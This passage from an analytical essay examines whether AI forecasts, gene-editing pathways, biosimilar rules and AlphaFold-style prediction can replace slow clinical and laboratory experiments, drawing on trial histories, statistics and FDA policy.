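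These tests take weeks, and Pfizer could have run them before enrolling 15,000 people. But the tests could not have shown how large the harm would be. Nothing known in 2006 implied a 58% increase in deaths, and an optimist could have argued that 72% more HDL would outweigh a little more aldosterone. A better reasoner would probably have advised Pfizer to fix the molecule first. Other companies would still have had to run long trials of similar drugs without the aldosterone effect to learn that raising HDL this way doesn't prevent heart attacks.

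The arrhythmia drugs are a harder case because their harm was arguably foreseeable. Extra beats may be only a sign of a badly scarred heart, in which case suppressing them would achieve nothing. Doctors also knew that drugs of this kind sometimes provoke dangerous rhythms, and physiologists had understood for decades how a slowed electrical signal can circle through damaged muscle. By the mid-1980s, some laboratories were taking dogs that had recovered from a heart attack and briefly blocking another artery to see whether the heart fibrillated. Testing encainide and flecainide in such dogs might have exposed the danger.

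However, the CAST investigators did watch for dangerous rhythms. Non-fatal ones were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so even close monitoring of living patients did not reveal the danger. Theory did not settle the question either, because beta-blockers, which also act on the heart's rhythm, were already known to save lives after a heart attack. Predicting the outcome required comparing the deaths prevented by removing stray beats with the deaths caused by slower signals during a new heart attack, and nobody had measured either. This was hard enough that the investigators continued with moricizine even after seeing two similar drugs raise deaths.

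The second argument is stronger. A better reasoner would have doubted that the drugs worked and might have persuaded doctors to stop prescribing them until the trial was over, which would have saved many lives. But it could hardly have known whether the drugs were harmful with enough certainty to make the trial unnecessary. The trial also gave a clear answer fairly quickly, 22 months after the first patient enrolled.

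Genetics now provides evidence that Pfizer lacked. In 2012, geneticists reported that people born with a variant that raises HDL alone have no fewer heart attacks than others, which suggests that HDL itself doesn't prevent them. Since chance decides which variants a child inherits, such comparisons resemble a randomised trial. Similar evidence suggested that another particle, lipoprotein(a), does cause heart disease. Genes set about 90% of a person's level, and the Novartis drug pelacarsen had lowered it by 80% in an earlier study, so success seemed almost certain, according to HealthDay's *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks* (2026). Novartis then followed 8,323 patients for seven years, and in September 2026 it announced that the drug had failed to reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

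Pelacarsen may still have some benefit. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) reports 380 cardiovascular events on the drug and 434 on placebo, from what it calls a subgroup analysis. The difference, about 12%, falls just short of statistical significance. More than a third of patients stopped taking the drug early, which could have hidden a modest benefit, although those who took it without interruption did no better than patients on placebo. In Bloomberg's *Novartis Drug Fails Key Test for New Heart Disease Approach*, a Citi analyst "would not declare the mechanism dead". Even so, the trial did not show the clear benefit that experts with modern genetics had confidently expected.

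### How accurate a model would have to be

Phase III trials sometimes give the wrong result, so a model that might replace them can be judged against their accuracy. Suppose half of the drugs entering phase III work, and each trial has an 80% chance of passing a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of passing one that doesn't. Out of 100 drugs, 40 that work and about one that doesn't would pass, so roughly 97% of the drugs that pass would work. A model that is right 95% of the time would come close to that.

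Proving such accuracy takes a long record. If a model's true accuracy is p, its chance of making n correct predictions in a row is p^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.95, n must be large enough that a less accurate model would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well:

0.95^n < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The model therefore needs 59 correct predictions in a row (0.95^59 is about 0.048), each checked against a completed trial. If it makes one mistake it needs 93 predictions in total, and if it makes two it needs 124. A model that is right exactly 95% of the time would fail the 59-prediction test 95% of the time, and even a model that is right 99% of the time would pass only slightly more than half the time.

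Collecting the 59 results need not take long, because the trials run in parallel and a model can make its predictions shortly before the results are announced. BioWorld counted 83 phase III announcements in May 2026, of which 17 were positive and one was of a trial that missed its main goal (Lanier, 2026, *Phase III wins in May span gene therapy, gout, and pancreatic cancer*). At 18 clear results a month, collecting 59 would take a little over three months.

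But someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 17 of those 18. Companies may announce good news sooner, and the usual phase III success rate is nearer 58%. A fair test therefore has to include plenty of failures. A company that wants to skip a trial needs to know how often drugs fail after the model has predicted success, so all 59 predictions should be of success. If the model predicted success for 58% of trials, it would take about 100 trials to collect 59 such predictions.

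Average accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes do. If 100,000 patients like those in CAST took encainide or flecainide for ten months, about 4,800 more of them would die than on placebo. A model could approve both drugs and still be right 95% of the time overall. Its mistakes would probably also be concentrated among drugs that work in a new way, because it would have the least data on them, and its record on familiar drugs would not reveal this. Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, propose that regulators test any model used for approval against real patients' outcomes, and that reviewers be able to see its training data and how it fails.

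### Testing models on past trials

There are many past trials on which to test a language model's predictions, but the model may have read the results during training and be repeating them rather than predicting them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepImagine*, counted 14,451 recent phase II and III drug trials with published results, and just over half had missed their main objective.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares two models that match except that one was also trained on planted documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions. The forecasting score of the model trained on those documents rose with their number, by 0.063 when there were 64 per question, while the other model's score barely changed. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably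 judge which of their knowledge is too recent. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), it is safer to use questions whose answers appeared after the model's training ended, or that nobody can answer yet.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems predict clinical trial results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues searched the web for the earliest mention of each trial's results and kept only trials with no mention before a cutoff date. On 857 questions about 240 trials that reported after August 2025, the best system reached a balanced accuracy of 74% at predicting whether one treatment would significantly beat another. Balanced accuracy averages the score on questions whose answer is yes and the score on those whose answer is no, so guessing gives 50%. A small neural network trained on registry data had the best score, 68%, at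 predicting whether a trial would meet a given endpoint. The language models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 on an older set of trials, whose results might have been in its training data. It scored 80% on endpoint questions from the older set and 58% on those from the newer one. Most of that drop probably came from the newer questions being harder rather than from memorised answers, because GPT-5 fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%, and Wang and colleagues flag only Opus as possibly contaminated.

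In early experiments, adding animal and observational studies made the language models' predictions worse, while adding the results of similar completed trials sometimes helped. So for now these systems depend on the slow experiments they might one day replace, and they would have had little useful evidence about the first drug of its kind.

Zheng and colleagues, from the same group, made better use of past trials with a system that starts from a completed trial and changes one feature at a time, such as the drug or the kind of patient, until the description matches the new trial. At each step, a language model estimates how the result would change. Averaging seven of these chains of estimates, each from a different past trial, gave a macro-F1 score of 81.2 on 701 of the newer questions. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for both answers, and this score implies that roughly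 one answer in six was wrong. At that rate, the chance of 59 correct answers in a row is about one in 47,000. The trial results were also public by the time the group published, so the group could have adjusted its method to fit them even if the models had never seen the answers.

### Forecasts made in advance

Some groups predict the size of a drug's effect as well as whether it works. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes a model that simulated a trial of evolocumab, a drug that lowers LDL. The model predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78, and the actual result was 0.75. The researchers say they finalized the model before the results came out, but their preprint appeared months afterwards, so readers have to trust them about the timing unless they recorded the forecast somewhere beforehand. Evolocumab had also prevented heart attacks in an earlier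 large trial, which made this a fairly easy case.

In 22 past heart trials, the same model's predictions of success were right 79% of the time. If companies had relied on these predictions instead of running phase III, about one in five of the drugs they sold would have failed the trial. Yesil Science also notes that the model cannot predict side effects unlike any in its data, which is the kind of harm torcetrapib caused.

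The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT provided more convincing evidence by giving Reuters its forecasts in July 2026, before the results were known. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, which carries the Reuters report, the company has been right about five of six trials. It correctly predicted both successes and disappointments, so it wasn't simply guessing the more common outcome. But coin tosses would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to over 99%. The company's one mistake was forecasting success for pelacarsen. Its co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said afterwards that "we got the mechanism wrong".

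BioinvestGPT has also predicted that zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, will fail in phase II trials for two bowel diseases, and that a lupus drug from Biogen will fail in phase III. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, doubts that AI can yet make definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen pointed out that regulators have approved only two drugs of that class for lupus, so a model trained on past trials may be biased towards predicting failure. Both have an interest in their own drugs, but Gallagher's objection is a good one, because that bias would discourage companies from developing drugs for the diseases that most need them.

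Prediction can be useful before it is good enough to replace a trial. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another company that simulates trials, told Reuters that the aim should be to run fewer trials that will fail. Suppose a model can correctly identify 80% of the drugs that would succeed in phase III and 80% of those that would fail. If 58 of 100 drugs would succeed, companies using the model would test 46 of those and 8 that would fail. The success rate would rise from 58% to 85%, though each trial would take as long as before. Companies could use the money and patients they saved to test other candidates, but they would also have abandoned 12 drugs that would have succeeded.

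## Treatments allowed without a conventional phase III trial

No AI model can yet predict trial results well enough to replace phase III trials, but regulators already allow some treatments without a conventional one. In 2025, doctors treated an infant with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. Regulators are also dropping the requirement for large trials of copies of biological drugs. In 2026, Moderna and Merck reported a phase III trial of a cancer vaccine in which every vaccinated patient received a different product. These cases help to separate delays caused by biology from those caused by rules.

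### A therapy for one patient

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, a liver enzyme that the body needs to turn ammonia into urea. Digesting protein produces ammonia, which damages the brain when it builds up. About half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. The others live on a low-protein diet and medication until they can have a liver transplant.

Doctors in Philadelphia designed a base editor to correct one of KJ's two faulty copies of the gene. A base editor changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *CRISPR's First Custom Cure* reports that the editor corrected the mutation in the livers of mice without worrying side effects, and that the team ran further safety tests in monkeys and cell cultures. They asked the FDA for permission to treat him when he was six months old and got it a week later.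 KJ received a low dose in late February 2025 and two more infusions in March and April.

The FDA's review took one week out of roughly seven months, so an instant decision would have shortened the project by only about 3%. Nearly all the time went into designing, making and testing the editor.

After the first dose, KJ could eat more protein without harm. His doctors also reduced his ammonia medication considerably, though he still needed some. A year later he was walking and talking, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026), which treated him. His doctors judged a liver sample too risky, so nobody knows how many of his cells the editor repaired.

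A phase III trial was not possible because the deficiency affects only roughly one newborn in 1.3 million, or about three a year in the United States. Even if all of them took part, a trial with 64 patients in each group would take more than 40 years to recruit, and few of the children would share KJ's mutation.

Such a trial would have had to show that repairing the gene helps, which doctors already had good reason to think. Parents who carry one faulty copy are healthy, so one working copy is enough. A liver transplant corrects the disease, so the gene only needs to be repaired in the liver.

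The trial would also have had to show that any improvement came from the treatment. To judge this, the doctors relied on natural history, the course that a disease takes without the new therapy. *Baby KJ's CRISPR Treatment* (2025), from the patients' foundation NUCDF, credits a long study of children with urea cycle disorders, the group of diseases that includes KJ's. The study helped researchers develop the treatment and measure its success. The therapy took six months to make, but it depended on much slower observation that others had already done.

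Natural history is very informative when patients rarely improve without treatment. If at most one in ten untreated children would improve as much as the treated children do, the chance that five in a row would do so is at most 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If half would, the chance is one in 32.

Long-term safety remains unknown. An editor that changes DNA in the wrong place could in principle cause cancer years later, and no comparison with past patients can rule that out in advance. KJ's doctors and parents accepted this risk because the alternative was so bad.

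### The plausible mechanism pathway

In November 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway based on KJ's case (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Outlines Plausible Mechanism Approval Pathway for Personalized Therapies*, 2025). For a treatment to qualify, researchers must have identified a specific molecular or cellular abnormality that the treatment acts on directly. They must also know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the treatment hit its target, and show that patients improve.

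The FDA's draft guidance of February 2026 leaves the legal standard unchanged, according to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026). A company still needs at least one adequate and well-controlled study, plus confirmatory evidence. But the first study in humans can now be the main evidence for approval, and where the course of the untreated disease is clear, researchers may compare patients with their own condition before treatment instead of with a control group. Phases I, II and III therefore no longer have to run one after another.

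KJ's doctors want to use the pathway for a single trial covering seven urea cycle disorders. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that good results in as few as five to ten patients could be enough for approval. So few patients may be enough to show a large benefit, but they provide very little evidence about safety. If none of ten patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 26%.

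In October 2026 the FDA added a second draft, which covers what happens after approval. A company would define an "individualized feature space", the limits within which its editor may vary from patient to patient. In most cases the company could then add a version for a new mutation on laboratory data alone, according to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026). The FDA would still expect clinical data where laboratory results do not reliably predict what happens in patients. The draft applies only to diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene.

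One slow round of clinical testing could thus support many quickly developed products. Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre before Prasad, joked in 2024 that researchers could not make "three billion visits to the FDA a year", one for each letter of the genome. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* names two companies that might benefit soon. One, Beam Therapeutics, is testing gene editors for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that four mutations cause in most Northern European populations.

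Neither draft binds the FDA, and it is unclear how the agency will apply them. Makary and Prasad left in spring 2026. Their successors have launched a Rare Disease Framework Initiative to make reviews more consistent, and the public could comment on it until 11 December. Company executives want to see action first, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

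They have reason to be wary, because the FDA recently rejected several rare-disease treatments that lacked a randomised control group, as Ropes & Gray points out. In November 2025, uniQure said the agency no longer considered a comparison with patients outside the trial adequate for its Huntington's disease gene therapy. Twelve patients on the high dose had declined 75% more slowly over three years than similar untreated people. I think the FDA's doubts were reasonable. Huntington's has a known genetic cause, but it progresses slowly and at different speeds from person to person, so a dozen patients could do well by chance or because doctors had selected them carefully.

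### Copies of biological drugs

Biological drugs such as antibodies come from living cells, so a competitor can make only a near copy, called a biosimilar. Regulators used to expect the maker of a biosimilar to run a comparative efficacy trial, in which several hundred patients take either the copy or the original to see whether both work equally well. The FDA estimates that such a trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average.

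In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping the comparative efficacy trial for most biosimilars. The maker must still show that the molecule matches the original drug's in detailed laboratory tests, reaches similar levels in human blood, and does not provoke more immune reactions than the original. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had proposed something similar that spring, and Britain's regulator had largely stopped asking for these trials in 2021. The FDA has also begun to accept some biosimilar data from outside the United States (Knobbe Martens, *FDA Issues Recommendations for the Development of Individualized Therapies*).

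The trials were a poor way of finding differences. Many drugs follow a curve like

E = E_max · D / (D + ED50)

where E is the effect, E_max the largest possible effect, D the dose and ED50 the dose that produces half the maximum. Doctors usually prescribe a dose high on the curve, where it is nearly flat. At nine times the ED50, a drug has 90% of its maximum effect. A copy that is 10% less potent acts like a dose of 8.1 times the ED50, which still has 89%.

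Suppose the original raises the share of patients who get better from 30% to 60%. The weaker copy would then raise it to about 59.7%. Researchers would need roughly 350,000 people in each group of a trial to detect that difference, whereas a good laboratory test can detect a 10% loss of potency with a few dozen samples. If laboratory tests can't find a difference, a trial with a few hundred patients is very unlikely to find one.

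The original drug's phase III trials had already shown that blocking its target helps patients, and years of use had revealed most of its side effects. The remaining uncertainty was whether the biosimilar differed from the original in a way that mattered. A biosimilar maker therefore still relies on evidence from a slow experiment, but one that someone else has already run.

Small differences can still be dangerous. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson changed an inactive ingredient in Eprex, a drug for anaemia. Some patients later developed antibodies that stopped them from making red blood cells. The reaction affected perhaps one or two in 10,000 users a year, so a comparative efficacy trial would almost certainly have missed it. Continued monitoring after approval is better protection against such rare reactions.

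Dropping the trial should bring cheaper copies to patients sooner and make more drugs worth copying, but it doesn't help patients whose diseases have no good drug to copy.

### A cancer vaccine that differs for every patient

Intismeran autogene, from Moderna and Merck, is a vaccine for people who have had melanoma removed and are at high risk of it returning. The companies sequence each patient's tumour, choose up to 34 mutations that the immune system might recognise, and make an mRNA vaccine that encodes them. Patients also take Keytruda, an antibody that blocks a signal that restrains the immune system.

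The phase III trial randomly assigned two-thirds of its patients to the vaccine plus Keytruda and one-third to Keytruda alone, according to Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma*. About 758 people were therefore each due to receive a different vaccine. The table combines phase III figures from RTTNews' *Merck, Moderna Personalized MRNA Caner Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk* (2026) with earlier results from Fierce Biotech's *Merck-Moderna cancer vaccine sustains 49% melanoma risk reduction at 5 years* (2026) and BioSpace's *ASCO*.

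| | Phase IIb | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 157 | 1,137 |
| Reduction in recurrence or death | 44% after two years, 49% after five | 42% after a median of 24.6 months |
| Reduction in distant spread or death | 59% after five years | 38% after a median of 24.6 months |

After two years, 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the others, or about one more person for every eight vaccinated. The trial has not yet shown whether vaccinated patients live longer. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, argues that recurrence-free survival "really is survival in this case" (BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3*), and the phase IIb data are consistent with his argument.

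Unlike KJ's therapy, this vaccine went through a phase III trial, which resolved whether the method of choosing mutations and making vaccines helps patients on average. Nobody tests whether an individual patient's vaccine works before injecting it. Instead, the companies rely on using the same selection software, manufacturing process and quality checks every time, so that the vaccines differ only in their sequences.

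Merck and Moderna asked the FDA in 2024 about seeking approval on the phase II data, and the agency discouraged them. The first phase IIb analysis was compatible with effects ranging from a 69% reduction in risk to a 2% increase. Another year of follow-up narrowed this to a reduction of between 9% and 71%, so the benefit could still have been small or large. Phase III has since confirmed the benefit, and the delay now looks harmful because the companies don't expect to launch before 2027. The FDA could not have known in 2024 that phase III would succeed, though it might have granted provisional approval while that trial was already recruiting.

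Phase III took about three years from the first patient to the announcement in August 2026. By then the typical patient had been in the trial for about two years, so most of the time was spent waiting to see whether cancers returned. The trial was event-driven and succeeded at a planned early analysis, sooner than some analysts had expected.

Improving the method may be harder. Suppose AI finds a better way of choosing the mutations, which prevents a fifth of the recurrences that still happen with the current vaccine. If the FDA wanted proof that the new version works better, a trial would need 631 recurrences or deaths. At the rates seen in phase III, it would have to follow about 3,900 patients for two years, more than three times as many as in the original trial. Companies could avoid this if a quick measure of immune response reliably predicted recurrence, but they would first have to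 validate that measure in patients.

Supporters of AI have cited the vaccine as an early success. Transformer calls this "a huge stretch", because the developers used ordinary machine learning and began years before today's language models existed.

### Drugs against unproven targets

KJ's gene editor was meant to return a gene to its normal sequence, which billions of people already have. A biosimilar puts the body into a state that the original drug has already produced in many patients. But the first drug against a new target may change the body in a way that has never happened in anyone, so knowing what causes the disease is much less helpful.

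Certain rare mutations, for example, increase the production of a protein fragment called amyloid and cause Alzheimer's disease at an early age. Eli Lilly's drug semagacestat blocked gamma-secretase, one of the enzymes that make amyloid, and early studies confirmed that it reduced amyloid production. In 2010 the company stopped two phase III trials with more than 2,600 patients because those on the drug were declining faster than those on placebo. Patients on the drug also had more skin cancers. Gamma-secretase cuts dozens of other proteins, and blocking it disrupted more than amyloid production.

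According to AGG's *New Frontier*, evidence such as a plausible biological cause and proof that the drug hit its target may help a treatment for an ultra-rare disease through the new pathway. Semagacestat had both, but it would not have met the full criteria, because most people with Alzheimer's don't have one of the causal mutations. JD Supra's *FDA Leadership Outlines “Plausible Mechanism” Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* describes the pathway as meant for well-defined abnormalities that a product addresses directly. But Tracy Beth Høeg, then the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said in February 2026 that it "could really apply to any diseases, even common", if they meet the criteria. How widely the pathway applies will depend largely on how strictly the FDA reads those criteria.

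Small studies also cannot detect the benefits such drugs usually have. Lecanemab, a later Alzheimer's drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. The difference from placebo was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a trial needs around 400 patients per group to detect it reliably. Comparing ten treated patients with past ones could not show a benefit this small, because people with Alzheimer's decline at very different speeds.

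### Approval before proof

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. To get it, a company only has to show that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but it must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. This standard is lower than the one applied to bone density in 2025, and it lets patients have the drug while that slow trial continues.

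The results have been mixed. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 accelerated approvals, each for a particular use of a cancer drug, that were granted between 2013 and 2017 and followed for more than five years.

| Outcome | Number of 46 approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still unresolved | 7 |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 |

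At least nine approvals therefore became permanent without evidence that patients lived longer or better, even though patients had taken the drugs for years. This doesn't prove the drugs were useless, since some confirmatory trials measured only tumour growth.

A mistaken approval can take years to reverse, as happened with Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 because women who took it in a trial were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no reduction in premature births and no benefit to the babies. The FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023, after a long dispute with the manufacturer.

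Accelerated approval can also work well. Imatinib, a leukaemia pill, received it in 2001 and turned a usually fatal cancer into one that most patients survive for many years. Its effect was so large that few people doubted it. Lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, got accelerated approval in January 2023 for clearing amyloid from the brain. Full approval followed six months later because its phase III trial was already complete before the first approval.

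That timing matters because keeping a placebo group is hard once the drug is available, as it was with the COVID-19 vaccines. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and in January 2025 the agency proposed how to apply that requirement. For AI-designed drugs, the rule would keep early access from delaying the trial that tests whether they work.

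### Proposals for reform

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI will produce more drug candidates than regulators can handle. He says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the FDA's or the EMA's process, and blames this partly on the assumption that most drugs are ineffective or unsafe. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods, so they can adopt the methods as soon as they work.

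Several of his suggestions concern the early stages. Simulated pharmacology would predict how a drug moves through the body and what it does there, which could help researchers choose doses and replace some animal tests. Regulators are becoming more open to such methods. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a procedure for judging whether an AI model is credible for a particular decision, and in April it announced a plan to phase out much animal testing for antibodies. In March 2025 the EMA accepted its first AI tool for use in trials, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Such tools can reduce errors and save months, but patients still have to take the drug long enough for an effect to show.

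Amodei also recommends synthetic control arms, which replace some or all placebo patients with data on past patients or with a model's predictions. If half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's phase III trial are due to get a placebo, replacing them all would cut recruitment from 26 months to 13. The whole stage would take 35 months instead of 48, a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

The main drawback is the loss of randomisation. In 1982 Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith compared studies of six therapies, some with past patients as controls and others with randomised controls. The new treatment came out ahead in 79% of the studies with past patients but in only 20% of the randomised trials. Comparisons with past patients can favour a new treatment because doctors tend to choose healthier patients for it and because general care improves over time. Better data and statistics can correct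 only for the differences that researchers have measured.

A safer use of AI is to keep a smaller placebo group. A model predicts from each patient's records how that person would do on placebo, and the analysis subtracts the predictable part of the variation. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is ρ, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 would cut the number by a quarter, or 80 patients in rentosertib's trial. If the model is poor, the trial is less likely than planned to detect a real effect, but the comparison is still fair. The EMA accepted a method of this kind in 2022.

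His most ambitious proposal is more flexible accelerated approval for treatments that "work really well out of the blue". But if a drug works that well and patients' outcomes are known quickly, a randomised trial can be small and short, so an exemption would save little time. It would save the most time for slow diseases, but those are where it is hardest to tell early whether a drug works.

Teslo wants more and faster human trials, especially early ones meant for learning. Her model is Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. In the United States, an ethics committee and the FDA both review the plan. Teslo reports, based on informal interviews, that Australian sites start about twice as fast. She would keep the FDA's power to halt trials and have it keep reviewing risky ones, such as trials of new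 kinds of gene therapy.

Her reform would help most when researchers need several rounds of trials. If a team runs three early trials in sequence, and each takes six months to set up and six to complete, halving the set-up time would cut the total from 36 months to 27. The extra human data could also improve the AI models that design the next candidates. Transformer contrasts her with Amodei, who wants less demanding trials, but regulators could adopt both proposals. Neither would make a long phase III trial much shorter without a better endpoint.

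Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, propose that regulators state what uncertainty each major requirement is meant to resolve. Regulators would then accept models, laboratory data or smaller studies where these can resolve it, and require a randomised trial where nothing else can. Epstein and Niazi would waive the efficacy trial for some biosimilars but not for a first drug against an untested Alzheimer's target. Niazi develops biological drugs and has long argued for fewer biosimilar trials, so he is not neutral, but the FDA now largely agrees.

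I find this the most convincing of the three proposals, but regulators can only list the uncertainties they have thought of. A suspicion of strokes was not the reason Merck tested odanacatib on 16,000 women, and the doctors who planned CAST thought the drugs were safe. A large randomised trial that counts deaths and serious illness can reveal harms nobody anticipated. That is a strong reason to keep the trial for a drug that works in a new way, even when every listed uncertainty seems resolved.

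## AlphaFold: a slow experiment replaced by prediction

A biosimilar can skip its efficacy trial because the same question can be settled faster with laboratory tests. Similarly, AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now replaces many laboratory measurements in structural biology, the study of the shapes of large biological molecules, by predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. In *Thinkism*, Kelly rejected a scenario in which a superhuman AI began by solving protein folding, but his opponents turned out to be largely right about this one problem.

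### How biologists measure a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but the folded protein is too small to see under an ordinary microscope.

The most common way to measure the shape is X-ray crystallography. Researchers insert the gene into cells that produce the protein in bulk, purify the protein and try to grow it into a crystal. They pass X-rays through the crystal and record how the rays scatter. Calculating the shape requires both the strength of each scattered ray and its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives, but the detector records only the strength. Researchers usually estimate the missing phases from the known structure of a similar protein,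 a method called molecular replacement.

Any of these steps can fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that one structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 to $300,000, and that a large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 finished fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited the protein structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the total before AlphaFold at roughly 150,000 unique protein structures. Protein sequence databases have hundreds of millions of entries, so fewer than one known protein in a thousand had a measured structure.

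### How AlphaFold learned, and how it was tested

AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, learned from the structures in the archive and from the sequences of related proteins in many species. The sequences help because, if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when a matching mutation occurs in the other. Pairs that change together are therefore probably close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. DeepMind also trained the system on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured.

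Biologists could judge the result fairly because they had been running a blind contest since 1994. Every two years, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Entrants receive only the sequences. The main score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P_d is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within d ångströms of their measured position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom. A prediction that places 70% of amino acids within one ångström, 90% within two, 98% within four and all of them within eight would score 89.5. The assessors treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

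Hill and Stein report that the winners' average rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program with 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it had published more than 200 million, covering almost every catalogued protein. Measuring that many at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion, though there would be no reason to measure them all, since many are near-copies of one another. The wait for a first usable structure fell from months or years to the time it takes to download a file.

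### Why prediction could replace the experiment

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, writes that protein folding had "all the right ingredients" for AI: a vast number of possible shapes, a measurable goal and decades of experimental data (Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*). Transformer gives a similar list and adds that biologists already had the tools to check the answers.

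The training data were the expensive part of AlphaFold. At $100,000 each, 150,000 structures would have cost $15 billion, and collecting them took about fifty years. The data were also unusually clean, because everyone deposited lists of atomic coordinates in the same archive. AlphaFold reduces the need for new experiments by drawing on a huge number of past ones, so its speed is poor evidence of how fast AI could advance fields that have no such archive.

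A protein's sequence contains most of the information needed to predict its shape. In experiments around 1960, Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme and found that it could refold by itself. A patient's response to a drug depends on much more than a sequence, including the patient's other diseases, other drugs they take, and events that haven't happened yet.

AlphaFold is also a partial answer to Kelly's objection that someone has to check every simulation against reality. The CASP assessors compared its predictions with measured structures for around a hundred proteins, and biologists then had good reason to trust it on millions of others. Each prediction includes a confidence score for every amino acid, so users can see which parts of the structure to treat with caution.

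### What it still gets wrong

AlphaFold's confidence scores are good but not perfect. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. Such errors can ruin the design of a drug that has to fit a small pocket. AlphaFold 2 also normally predicts a single shape, but many proteins change shape when they bind a drug or a partner molecule, or enter a more acidic part of the cell. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Experiments had covered about 17% of the amino acids in human proteins before AlphaFold, which raised the share with a confident structure to about 58%.

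AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its predictions still depend heavily on similar examples in the archive. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and competing models on drug-like molecules bound to proteins, using structures published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell steeply as the test cases became less similar to that data. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs reported a large improvement on such unfamiliar cases, but it has kept its model private, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

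As of 2026, predicting the basic fold of an ordinary protein is routine, while motion, unusual complexes and new drug molecules remain difficult. Researchers also use structure prediction to design new proteins, with mixed success. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models ran a campaign to design proteins that bind to 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs worked in the laboratory, but the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Designers therefore still have to make and test their proteins, though they need to test fewer when the success rate is higher.

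### What happened to the laboratories

Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment after AlphaFold's predictions came out in 2021, even though one structural biologist told Transformer's reporter at the time that "everything I've been working on is just … done". Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures deposited in the archive between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline after the release. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period relied on data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

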